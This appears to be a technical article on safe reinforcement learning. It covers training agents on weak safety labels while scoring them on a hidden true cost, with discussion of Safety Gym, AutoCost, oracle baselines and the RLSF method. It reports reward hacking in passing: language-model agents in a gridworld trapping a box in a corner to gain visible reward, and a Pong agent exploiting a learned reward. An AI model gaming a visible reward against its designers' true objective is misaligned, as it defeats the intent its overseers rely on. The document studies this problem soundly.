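# Scoring safe reinforcement learning on a true cost that the learner never sees

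## What it means to train on weaker feedback and score on the true cost

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. For example, a simulated robot has to reach a goal while keeping out of hazard zones, and the simulator returns two numbers at each step: a reward for progress and a cost for being inside a hazard. Outside a simulator, nobody may have written such a cost function, so some researchers train agents on weaker feedback, meaning any safety signal that carries less information than the cost at every step, such as one label for a whole episode or a choice between two episodes. Most of these experiments still run in simulators, where a script gives the labels instead of a human. After training, the researchers score the agent on the true cost function, which they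 withheld from it. How much that score establishes depends on where else in the experiment they used the cost function.

### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$ and a budget $d$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One run of the policy yields a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that episode, and a contiguous part of a trajectory is a segment. The agent has to solve

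$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the trajectories that the policy produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Papers usually report the total per episode without discounting.

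The true cost is the function $c$ in the simulator's code, which the experiment treats as the definition of unsafe behaviour. The budget, also called the threshold or limit, is the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained problems of this kind as the standard formalism for safe exploration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they describe the threshold as "a human-selected hyperparameter". A learned cost $\hat c$ is a model that researchers fit to feedback and use in training in place of $c$.

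Most of the experiments solve the constrained problem with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a policy-gradient method that runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than average, and shifts the policy towards them in small steps. The Lagrangian part adds the cost to the objective with a weight $\lambda$, so that the agent maximises $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$, the form that *SHAPO* (2026) gives. Between policy updates, the algorithm adjusts the weight by the rule $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha(J_c-d)$, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out, and keeps it from falling below zero. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01 and a budget $d$ of 25, an average cost $J_c$ of 30 raises the weight by 0.05 and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems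 Engineering* (2025) calls this dual gradient ascent on the multiplier. Ray and colleagues point out that the right value for a fixed penalty, the simpler alternative, can't be worked out from a safety requirement beforehand. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* reports that the adjustable weight oscillates and overshoots, so that agents break the constraint during training. The rule also requires an estimate of $J_c$ at every update, and if that estimate comes from a learned cost, its errors affect both the policy and the weight.

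### One episode, four signals

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps in a simulator that assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and 0 to every other step. Thirty steps are unsafe, so the true cost is 30, and the budget is 25. Of the unsafe steps, 18 fall between steps 201 and 300, and the other 12 between steps 601 and 700.

| Feedback | What the labeller reports | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
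| Per step | 1,000 labels, 30 of them "unsafe" | Nothing |
| Per 100-step segment | 10 labels: the third and seventh segments "unsafe", the other eight "safe" | Which steps were unsafe, and how many |
| Per trajectory | 1 label: "unsafe", because 30 exceeds 25 | Where the cost arose, and how far it exceeded the budget |
| Comparison with an episode of cost 20 | 1 choice: the other episode is better | Whether either episode is within the budget |

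A simulated labeller, a script that replaces the human, computes all four answers from the true cost. It either copies the thousand numbers, checks each block of a hundred for a 1, compares their sum with 25, or compares their sum with that of the other episode. The answers differ a good deal in how much of the true cost they leave out.

They also depend on the labelling rule, so "trajectory-level feedback" can mean different signals in different papers. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the labeller marks a segment as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. If the same 30 unsafe steps had been spread evenly, three to each hundred, that rule would have marked all ten segments as unsafe. In *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), the labeller adds up the cost and marks a trajectory as unsafe only when the total exceeds the budget. The episode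 of cost 20 is safe under this rule, but unsafe under the first rule if the whole episode is treated as one segment.

A comparison only ranks two episodes by cost. Costs of 30 and 20 give the same answer as 300 and 290, or 6 and 2, so a learner with comparisons alone cannot locate the budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) therefore pairs each comparison with a safe-or-unsafe label for both episodes, where "safe" means that the true total cost is within the budget.

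Labels for single episodes also match the constraint imperfectly, because the constraint applies to the average cost. A policy that has cost 0 in half of its episodes and 40 in the other half averages 20, which is within the budget, yet half of its episodes are labeled "unsafe". If a policy instead has cost 20 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth, its average of 28 is over the budget, even though nine of the ten episodes are labeled "safe".

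### Why researchers withhold the cost and then report it

The case for withholding the cost starts with tasks such as driving, where unsafe behaviour is hard to specify. A reward for a short journey time is easy to write, as Chirra and colleagues observe, but a cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and all other unsafe driving, and people disagree about what counts as unsafe. Even a complete function could take a lot of computation, since it has to account for neighbouring vehicles and pedestrians in a detailed simulator. Low and Kumar add that designers often work from an incomplete model of the environment and would have to anticipate every unsafe behaviour. Ray and colleagues had already addressed a similar objection to constrained reinforcement learning itself, that designers who make mistakes in reward functions will also make them in cost functions,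 so the constraint merely moves the problem. They replied that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs.

These reasons describe more than one situation. Sometimes the true cost takes a lot of resources to compute, but an engineer can still compute it for a sample of trajectories. Chirra and colleagues allow for this, since their evaluator may be a person or a system that calculates the cost of selected trajectories. A labelling script is close to what that engineer would use in practice, and a final check against the true cost is feasible. When the cost is subjective or nobody can write it down, the script is a substitute for a person, and the final check can't be done outside the experiment. Papers tend to give both kinds of reason together, but the same experiment is much better evidence for an engineer who can compute the true cost than for a designer who can't.

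The reasons for reporting the true cost are mostly practical. Training pushes a policy towards behaviour that scores as safe under the learned cost, so evaluating the policy on that same cost would count the cost model's errors as successes. The simulator computes the true cost automatically at every step of every run, for every method compared. Other researchers can repeat the measurement exactly, which they could not do with a panel of human judges.

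### Origins in 2017

The practice uses a measure that the agent never observes and labels that a script computes from that measure. Two papers from 2017 are clear examples.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small grid environments, each with two functions. The agent observes the reward function $R$ but never the performance function $R^*$, which measures what the designers want, including both the task and safety. In one environment, a box stands in the agent's path. The reward function gives 50 points for reaching the goal and deducts 1 point per step, so the agent gets the most reward by taking the shortest route and pushing the box out of the way. The performance function also deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent cannot move it back. Two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, got high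 reward but did badly on the performance function in this environment and three others.

Leike and colleagues expected the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent on a function it does not observe. They answered that designers do misstate their objectives, and said they wanted agents to follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter. They would not count it as progress if an agent trained by "peeking" at the performance function, or if people gave feedback on its behaviour in the evaluation environment. Later work on learned costs mostly departs from the second condition, because its scripts label behaviour in the same tasks used to score the final policy.

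In the gridworlds, the hidden function served only to evaluate agents that had learned from the visible reward alone. Researchers have since put language-model agents into the same environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average observed reward of 32.32 and an average hidden reward of 22.82 in the box environment. The gap of 9.5 is almost the full corner penalty, which suggests that the agents trapped the box in a corner nearly every time. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tells its agents the grid layout and how each action works but doesn't mention safety objectives or hidden rewards, so the agents have to work out the danger from experience.

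Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the hidden function a further job. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the reward. Human raters compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and the researchers fitted a reward model $\hat r$ to the answers. The model takes the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 to be

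$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)},$$

where $o$ and $a$ are the observations and actions in each clip. In parallel runs they replaced the raters with a "synthetic oracle", a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. (Synthetic feedback as such was older; they cite an experiment of 2012.) They then plotted every agent's performance on that same true reward. On the robotics tasks 700 synthetic labels brought the agents nearly level with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and 1,400 labels put them slightly ahead. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task. The Atari games were harder, and on Breakout and Space Invaders the agents with synthetic labels never caught up.

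Labels from a script are easier to collect than labels from a person. Each robotics curve for synthetic labels averages five runs, while the curve for human labels is a single run, because the human experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. The same paper also shows why it is useful to score the agent on the true reward. When the researchers trained the reward model only on clips from the beginning of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever winning any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The agent had maximised the part of the true reward that the learned reward captured.

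Christiano and colleagues also guarded against less obvious leaks. In the standard robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so the learner can get information about the task from the episode's length. They replaced those endings with a penalty in the hidden reward. They also deleted the reward's penalty for large torques, because a human watching a clip cannot see torque. That was sensible, but it means they edited the "true" reward to fit what a rater could perceive, which only the author of a simulator can do.

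Learning costs instead of rewards from preferences introduces a problem with constant offsets. The preference formula depends on the difference between two sums, so adding the same constant to every step does not change the fit when the clips are of equal length. An agent that maximises reward over episodes of fixed length also behaves the same with or without the constant, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero. With costs, however, the constant can change whether an episode is within budget. An extra 0.01 per step adds 10 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode, which could raise it from 20 to 30 and put it over a budget of 25 without changing any comparison.

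### Six places where the true cost can enter

Since those papers the true cost has found its way into more parts of the typical experiment. It can enter at six points.

1. Generating labels. Chirra and colleagues use an automated script that reads the underlying cost function, and Low and Kumar use a script as well. A user without the true cost would need people, or some other instrument, to produce the labels.

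2. Fixing the budget. Chirra and colleagues give the learner the budget as a known number. Low and Kumar withhold it, but their script compares each total with 25 before it issues a label, so the number arrives inside the labels. Either way the budget is in units of the true cost, and a passenger who finds a drive too aggressive has no figure in those units to offer.

3. Collecting data. Low and Kumar train their safety model in advance on trajectories from DSRL, a public collection for offline safe reinforcement learning, after a script has labelled them. If agents with access to the true cost produced part of such a collection, it will contain examples close to the boundary between safe and unsafe that a user starting from nothing would lack. Episode endings belong here as well, wherever a simulator stops the run at a violation.

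4. Choosing settings, checkpoints or policies. Li and colleagues train with four values of one parameter of their cost model and compare the resulting policies by return and true cost. As an analysis of the method this is harmless. It becomes selection on the true cost when the comparison decides which setting to report, because a user without the true cost could not have made that choice.

5. Training the oracle baseline. An oracle baseline is a comparison agent that learns directly from the true cost, usually by PPO-Lagrangian. Claims of near-optimal performance mean performance near this agent's, so they depend on how well the researchers tuned it and on which of its runs they report.

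6. Scoring. After training, Low and Kumar run each policy for 100 fresh episodes and report the average return and the average true cost. Chirra and colleagues use a violation rate for tasks with a budget of zero, by which they mean the share of steps in an episode that are unsafe. Elsewhere a violation rate may mean the share of episodes, and by that measure our episode with 30 unsafe steps in 1,000 counts as a whole violation instead of 3 per cent.

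Scoring is the only use of the true cost that is purely evaluation. The labels, the budget, the data and the choice of settings all pass information about the true cost to the learner or to the people who configure it, and the oracle baseline determines what the score is compared with. None of this is improper. A simulated labeller needs a source for its labels, and Chirra and colleagues and Low and Kumar say openly that theirs come from the true cost. But experiments described in abstracts as having an "unknown cost" differ widely in how much the true cost contributed, so two equal scores may not be equal achievements.

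### Two claims that a good score might support

If a policy from such an experiment earns a high reward and keeps its true cost within the budget, the modest claim is that the method recovered this particular cost function from these particular labels well enough to train a safe policy. It is more ambitious to claim that the method would work where no such function exists, which is the situation that motivates most of the papers.

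A true-cost score is strong evidence for the modest claim, with two qualifications. First, it is evidence about behaviour, not about the learned cost itself. A learned cost that exaggerates danger everywhere will also produce a policy within the budget, and a robot that never moves will stay within it too, so cost figures mean little without the reward beside them. Second, the result depends on how well the labels suit the learner. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that in its synthetic tests, each model learns from preferences that match its own assumptions about how preferences arise. When the labelling script and the learner share a rule, the experiment tests the method under the best possible conditions.

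Christiano and colleagues proposed evaluating their method quantitatively when a known reward function generates the preferences, and qualitatively when no reward function is available. They remarked that the method would be of practical use in the second case. For that case, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. They had no reward function to compute a score from, so they offered videos as the result. Chirra and colleagues concede that they simulated their feedback and that human feedback is often noisy. Li and colleagues list the assumption of noise-free feedback among the limitations of their work.

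Noise is only part of the difference between the two claims, since people may want something other than what the simulator's function measures. On the robotics task Ant, the agent did clearly better with human labels than with synthetic ones, apparently because raters were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than a standard agent trained on the true reward. In both cases, the raters' departure from the true function happened to help. A poor score therefore does not quite rule out the ambitious claim, although if a method fails on perfect labels from a simple function, there is little reason to expect it to do better with labels from people. A good score is almost no evidence of how the method would perform when raters depart from the true cost in less helpful ways,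 because labels that a script computes from the true cost always match it.

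## The cost function of Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Many experiments on weaker feedback take their true cost from two related collections of simulated robot tasks. The older one, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), is a set of tools for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. Ray and colleagues, who built it, already suggested using it to test whether agents learn safety requirements that nobody spells out, for example from human preferences. Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt and extended the collection as *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023).

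### What the simulator counts

In Safety Gym's navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The three robots are Point, which moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each pairing of robot and task comes with no dangers (level 0), some (level 1) or many (level 2), and levels 1 and 2 together make 18 environments with constraints. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, which stops the agent from memorising a safe route.

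The dangers are hazards (circles on the ground that the robot can enter freely), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and wrong buttons. At each step the simulator returns a cost for each kind of danger and an aggregate cost. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues set the aggregate to

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any unsafe interaction occurs at step } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

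The total cost of an episode is the number of unsafe steps. A step counts only once even if the robot touches a vase while inside a hazard.

Safety-Gymnasium adds velocity tasks, in which standard simulated bodies such as Ant and Humanoid earn more reward the faster they run. The cost is 1 at every step where the speed $v$ exceeds a limit $v_{\text{limit}}$, and 0 otherwise. For a body that moves in a plane, $v=\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$, and for one that moves along a line, $v=|v_x|$. This definition comes from the appendix of the paper by Ji and colleagues. The reported results fit it, although the main text describes the cost as the speed itself. On the HalfCheetah task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of about 3,025 for running and had a cost of 0.00, which would be impossible if the cost were the speed itself. The formula does not specify the limit, so someone has to choose one for each body.

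### The budget of 25

Safety Gym provides a cost function, but users set the budget. For their own experiments, Ray and colleagues chose a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows 2.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe. They did not give a derivation for this number. Ji and colleagues kept 25 for all their tasks, and Low and Kumar also use it.

Ray and colleagues justify using a threshold by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. It is hard to see why that point should lie at 25 steps of contact with a pillar. A threshold of 25 also requires very different reductions in different tasks. Ji and colleagues report that unconstrained PPO has an average cost of 32.70 on DoggoPush1, so a constrained agent needs to reduce it by about a quarter. On the Ant velocity task, the unconstrained cost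 is 943.57, so the agent has to reduce it by 97 per cent.

### Versions and known defects

Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, an interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator that has had no updates or support since 2021. Safety-Gymnasium uses MuJoCo directly and installs with a single command, so it is more practical for new work. Other projects, such as the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), also use Safety Gym's code.

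Ji and colleagues also reduced the excessive oscillation of Safety Gym's Point and Car robots by adjusting their model parameters. As a result, tasks with the same name have different dynamics in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, and their scores are not directly comparable.

According to Safety Gym's documentation, the level 1 Goal environments contain a vase and the level 1 Push environments contain a pillar, but the simulator does not penalise the robot for hitting either. A robot could hit the vase in every episode and still have a true cost of zero.

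### What the count leaves out

A cost of 1 per unsafe step measures how long an unsafe condition lasts, but not how severe it is. A robot that brushes a pillar for one step has a cost of 1, and so does a robot that hits it at full speed and bounces off in one step. A robot that rests gently against the pillar for 50 steps has a cost of 50. In the velocity tasks, a step at 1 per cent over the limit has the same cost as a step at twice the limit.

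Counting steps inside a hazard can even give the riskier behaviour a lower cost. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to cross a hazard slowly and 5 steps to cross it fast. The slow crossing costs four times as much. A person watching might well prefer the slow crossing, but a script that compares true costs will always select the fast one. An agent that learns from the script is then rewarded for matching the count, and the final score cannot reveal the problem because it uses the same count.

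### Equal averages and different worst cases

The constraint applies to the average cost over episodes, so it also does not account for how the cost is distributed among them. The table compares two invented policies in episodes of 1,000 steps. Policy A is unsafe for 20 steps in every episode. Policy B is safe throughout 98 per cent of its episodes and unsafe at every step in the other 2 per cent.

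| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 20 | 20 |
| Average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes | 20 | 400 |
| Share of episodes with a cost of 100 or more | 0 | 2 per cent |
| Chance that ten test episodes contain no unsafe step | 0 | 82 per cent |

Both policies satisfy a budget of 25 and would look equally safe if a paper reported only average costs. The second row of the table is the conditional value at risk, the expected cost over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For Policy B it is 400, because the worst five episodes in every hundred include two that cost 1,000 each and three that cost nothing. The third row is the probability that the cost reaches a given level, and a limit on that probability is called a chance constraint. Ray and colleagues mention constraints on both measures as possible extensions, but their experiments constrain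 the average.

The last row shows that a small test can reverse the ranking. There is a probability of $0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$ that ten episodes of Policy B contain no unsafe step, in which case the tester would conclude that B is safer than A. With 100 episodes, the number that Low and Kumar use, this probability falls to about 0.13.

Averages over time have a similar weakness. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps over all of training, but they concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. That may be enough for an agent that learns in a simulator, but one that learns on a real robot would also do harm before its final policy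 was ready.

With a budget of zero, a limit on the average cost is also a limit on the worst case, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if practically every episode has a cost of zero. Zero is also the natural budget for accidents that nobody would accept even once.

### AutoCost

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested whether agents trained on Safety Gym's own cost can meet a budget of zero. It used PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to enforce the constraint at every policy update. The average cost settled near 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but when the budget was zero, both agents still violated the constraint after training had converged.

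The researchers first tried simpler remedies. Under a budget of −1, which no policy can satisfy, CPO reached zero violations but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as before. They then replaced the cost with a denser one,

$$c(s_t)=\max\big(d(s_{t-1})-d(s_t),\,0\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest danger, so that the agent pays whenever it moves closer. CPO soon stopped violating the constraint, but again its reward suffered. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward.

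AutoCost automates this kind of adjustment. It leaves the true cost in place and adds a second, searched cost, which a small neural network with 41 parameters computes from the robot's sensor readings of nearby dangers. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Generate 50 candidate networks at random.
2. For each candidate, train a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent on the sum of the two costs.
3. Rank the candidates by the average true cost of the two trained agents, and keep the best 10 per cent. If more than 10 per cent reach zero, keep those with the highest reward.
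4. Produce the next generation by adding random noise to the surviving parameters or rescaling them, and repeat.

The search ran for seven stages in one environment, where a Point robot had to reach goals among hazards. Each stage trained two agents for each of 50 candidate costs, for a total of 700 training runs. He and colleagues then tested the chosen cost over five random seeds, both in that environment and in others that the search had not used. With the Point and Car robots, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both reached zero violations on all four combinations of two tasks and two kinds of danger. Agents trained without the chosen cost did not reach zero on the Point tasks. With the Doggo robot, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, and CPO failed to earn meaningful reward with or without the chosen cost. Adding the chosen cost also lowered the reward.

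A map of the searched cost shows that it penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard, before any violation occurs. This is a safety margin, which a person can build by hand. When the researchers tripled the margin, PPO-Lagrangian also reached zero, though with much less reward than it had with the searched cost.

Ray and colleagues had noted a likely reason the original cost failed. Learners that do not store old experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. A cost that is zero everywhere outside the hazard gives such a learner less information as its violations become rare. A cost that rises near the hazard still provides a signal after the robot stops entering it.

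The true cost still played a part in this result. AutoCost used it to select candidates, and the agents that reached zero violations trained on both costs together. In a further experiment, agents trained on the searched cost alone had far fewer violations than agents trained on the true cost alone, though neither group reached zero. The searched cost was therefore the better training signal, even when success was measured by the true cost.

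### Why the oracle baseline is no upper bound

The best possible score is the solution of the constrained problem, the highest reward $J^*$ among all policies within the budget. No one has computed $J^*$ for the Safety Gym tasks, and an oracle baseline does not necessarily reach it, even with access to the true cost. The baseline's reward is a lower bound on $J^*$, apart from sampling error, only if the baseline stays within the budget.

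Ji and colleagues report scores on two tasks that show how far a baseline may fall short. TRPO-Lagrangian has the same adjustable cost weight as PPO-Lagrangian but uses trust region policy optimisation, an older relative of PPO. Both constrained agents train on the true cost with a budget of 25.

| Agent | PointGoal1: reward | PointGoal1: cost | RacecarGoal1: reward | RacecarGoal1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
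| PPO, no constraint | 26.32 | 48.20 | 11.29 | 106.40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.46 | 37.62 | 2.90 | 12.70 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | 13.40 | 19.20 |

On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the budget and still earns less reward than TRPO-Lagrangian, which stays within it. On RacecarGoal1, both stay within the budget, but TRPO-Lagrangian earns more than four times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian and also more than unconstrained PPO. Removing a constraint can't lower the best achievable reward, so unconstrained PPO must also be well short of its optimum.

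The choice of implementation for the same algorithm can matter as much. Ji and colleagues compared their version of PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 with OpenAI's earlier code. Theirs earned 47 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward at 1.5 times the budget, and OpenAI's earned 66 per cent at 0.77 times the budget. Ray and colleagues tuned their baselines by hand and warned against taking the results as the best that each type of algorithm could do. In their Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian's average return, as a fraction of PPO's, rounds to 0.0, so a robot could match that oracle's return while hardly moving.

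Suppose a new method, trained on labels alone, earned a reward of 13 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 24. It would beat PPO-Lagrangian on both measures, so a claim that it outperforms an agent trained on the true cost would be true, but it would also earn about a third less reward than TRPO-Lagrangian. The AutoCost result suggests one way a method could beat an agent trained on the true cost. A cost model fitted to labels for whole segments may assign some cost to the steps leading up to a violation, which would create a safety margin by accident. A method can therefore beat the oracle without recovering the true cost accurately, and doing so does not indicate a mistake in the experiment. A comparison with the oracle is still useful as long as readers can see whether a stronger agent was available.

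### Tasks built backwards from a known optimum

A benchmark could avoid this uncertainty if its designers knew the best solution in advance. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, create such tasks by working backwards. They begin with an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and a value function $V^*$, which gives the lowest total cost achievable from each state. They then construct dynamics and a cost for which these are the correct answers. To certify a task, they check the quantity

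$$\mathcal{R}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]-V^*(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. It has to be zero when $a$ is the optimal action and must not be negative for any other action.

A one-dimensional case without randomness or discounting illustrates this. The state is a single number $s$, each step costs $s^2+a^2$, and we require that $V^*(s)=2s^2$. If the action is simply added to the system's own movement, the formula gives the dynamics $s'=\sqrt{1.5}\,s+a$. Without intervention, the state grows by about 22 per cent per step. The optimal action is $a=-0.816s$, which brings the next state to $0.408s$. The present step then costs $1.667s^2$ and all later steps cost $2(0.408s)^2=0.333s^2$, which add up to the required $2s^2$. If a learner settles on the weaker action $a=-0.5s$, its total cost starting from $s=1$ is 2.63 instead of the optimal 2. The optimality gap, which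 is the excess cost divided by the optimal cost, is therefore 32 per cent, a figure that can't be calculated just by comparing two learners.

The learner observes the cost of each step but not $V^*$ or $\pi^*$, which are used only for evaluation. In experiments on weaker feedback, by contrast, researchers withhold the cost function itself. The tasks also have one cost to minimise and no separate safety budget, but the same idea could extend to constrained problems. If a policy $\pi^*$ maximises $J_r-\lambda J_c$ for some weight $\lambda\ge 0$, no policy with an equal or lower cost can earn more reward. A designer could therefore set the budget to $J_c(\pi^*)$ and know the constrained optimum exactly. The designer could then give the learner labels instead of costs and measure how much reward was lost because of the weaker feedback.

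Ouerdane and colleagues compared five standard algorithms, all with full access to the cost, on simulated arms and vehicles. None came closest to the optimum on every task. TD3 came closest on arms with random starting positions, and PPO on arms with a fixed starting position and on vehicles that respond to commands with a delay. If the distance between a fully informed agent and the optimum varies this much from task to task, the same is probably true of oracle baselines in Safety Gym, where the distance is unknown.

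Tasks with known optima are less realistic because the designers choose the dynamics to make the known answer correct. The simplest constructions also rely on quadratic costs like the one above. In the version with random disturbances, the disturbances must average zero and be independent over time, which excludes a gust of wind that lasts several steps. The version with incomplete observations gives the learner a specially designed signal that the designers describe as not physically natural. They present the tasks as a complement to broader benchmarks and real-world tests, and warn that researchers could overfit their methods to the generated families.

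## RLSF, trained on labels for parts of a trajectory

Chirra and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, or RLSF. While the agent trains, RLSF learns a cost from safe-or-unsafe labels and uses it to constrain the agent. Each label covers a segment, and the researchers choose its length, which determines how weak the feedback is. In some tasks one label covers a whole episode of 1,000 steps, and in others it covers a single step.

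### The training loop

RLSF alternates between collecting data and learning from them. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of trajectories.
2. The algorithm picks out the trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states.
3. The labeller sees each of these trajectories whole, then labels its consecutive segments of $k$ steps. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.
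4. The algorithm adds the labelled steps to a buffer and retrains the cost model.
5. The cost model assigns a cost to every step of the round, labelled or not, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy.

The labeller works between rounds because the agent may have to act in real time. A segment is labelled unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, and Chirra and colleagues expect people to apply this rule more consistently than one based on the number of violations or on overall impression. RLSF restricts the cost of each step to 0 or 1. The learned cost and the true cost are then both counts of unsafe steps, so the same budget can apply to each.

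### From segment labels to a cost for each step

Let $p(s,a)$ be the model's estimate of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its estimated probability of being safe is $\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood gives each unsafe segment a loss of $-\log\big(1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)\big)$. The product approaches zero as segments get longer. If every step has a probability of 0.99, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. When Chirra and colleagues tried to minimise this loss directly, the gradients soon vanished or exploded.

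They therefore use a surrogate loss, which replaces

$$1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)\qquad\text{by}\qquad \prod_t\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The replacement gives each step the label of its segment, so every step in an unsafe segment is treated as unsafe. A neural network learns to predict these labels one step at a time. Unsafe steps always get the right label, but a safe step is labeled unsafe if any other step in its segment is unsafe.

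The surrogate loss is an upper bound on the original loss, but the bound can be very loose. For an unsafe segment of two steps with estimates of 0.9 and 0.2, the original loss is $-\ln(1-0.18)\approx 0.20$, while the surrogate is $-\ln(0.1\times 0.8)\approx 2.53$. With perfect estimates, 1 for the safe step and 0 for the unsafe one, the original loss is zero and the surrogate is infinite. The bound therefore gives little assurance that the model is accurate. The method relies instead on how often each state appears in safe and in unsafe segments.

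The estimate that minimises the surrogate loss is

$$p_*(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)},$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ are the frequencies with which the state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF sets the learned cost $c_*(s,a)$ to 1 if this estimate is below $\tfrac12$, and to 0 otherwise.

### Labelling only unfamiliar trajectories

A state counts as novel if no labelled trajectory has contained it before. Since a simulated robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, RLSF groups similar states with a technique called SimHash. It multiplies the state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the $n$ resulting numbers, so that states pointing in similar directions tend to get the same code. A larger $n$ makes the groups smaller. A trajectory goes to the labeller if at least $e$ of its states are novel. (The pseudocode in the paper has this test the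 wrong way round, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the text.)

As the policy stabilizes, it reaches fewer new states, so label requests decline without a schedule. Chirra and colleagues confirmed that the cost model was less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones. In a comparison over three seeds, novelty sampling made about 1,950 requests and did better than four alternatives that made 2,000 each. The alternatives chose trajectories at random or by the model's uncertainty, at a constant or decreasing rate. The selection rule does not use the true cost, so a user without one could apply it unchanged.

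### Why the learned cost errs towards caution

Suppose five labelled segments contain a particular safe state. Two of the segments are safe, and three are unsafe because of something elsewhere in the segment. The estimate is $2/(2+3)=0.4$, which is below $\tfrac12$, so RLSF gives this safe state a cost of 1. Two more safe segments containing the state would raise the estimate to $4/7\approx 0.57$ and correct the mistake.

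The opposite mistake can't happen as long as the labels are right. Every segment that contains an unsafe state is itself unsafe, so $d_g$ is zero for that state, the estimate is zero, and the learned cost is 1. The learned cost is therefore at least as high as the true cost everywhere, and for a policy $\pi$ the difference is the discounted number of visits to misclassified safe states:

$$J_{c_*}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\big\{c(s_t,a_t)=0,\ d_b(s_t,a_t)>d_g(s_t,a_t)\big\}\Big].$$

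Suppose a policy has a true cost of 20 and visits our harmless state eight times per episode. Ignoring the discount, its learned cost is 28. If the budget is 25, PPO-Lagrangian will push the policy away from that state, which may reduce its reward without making it safer.

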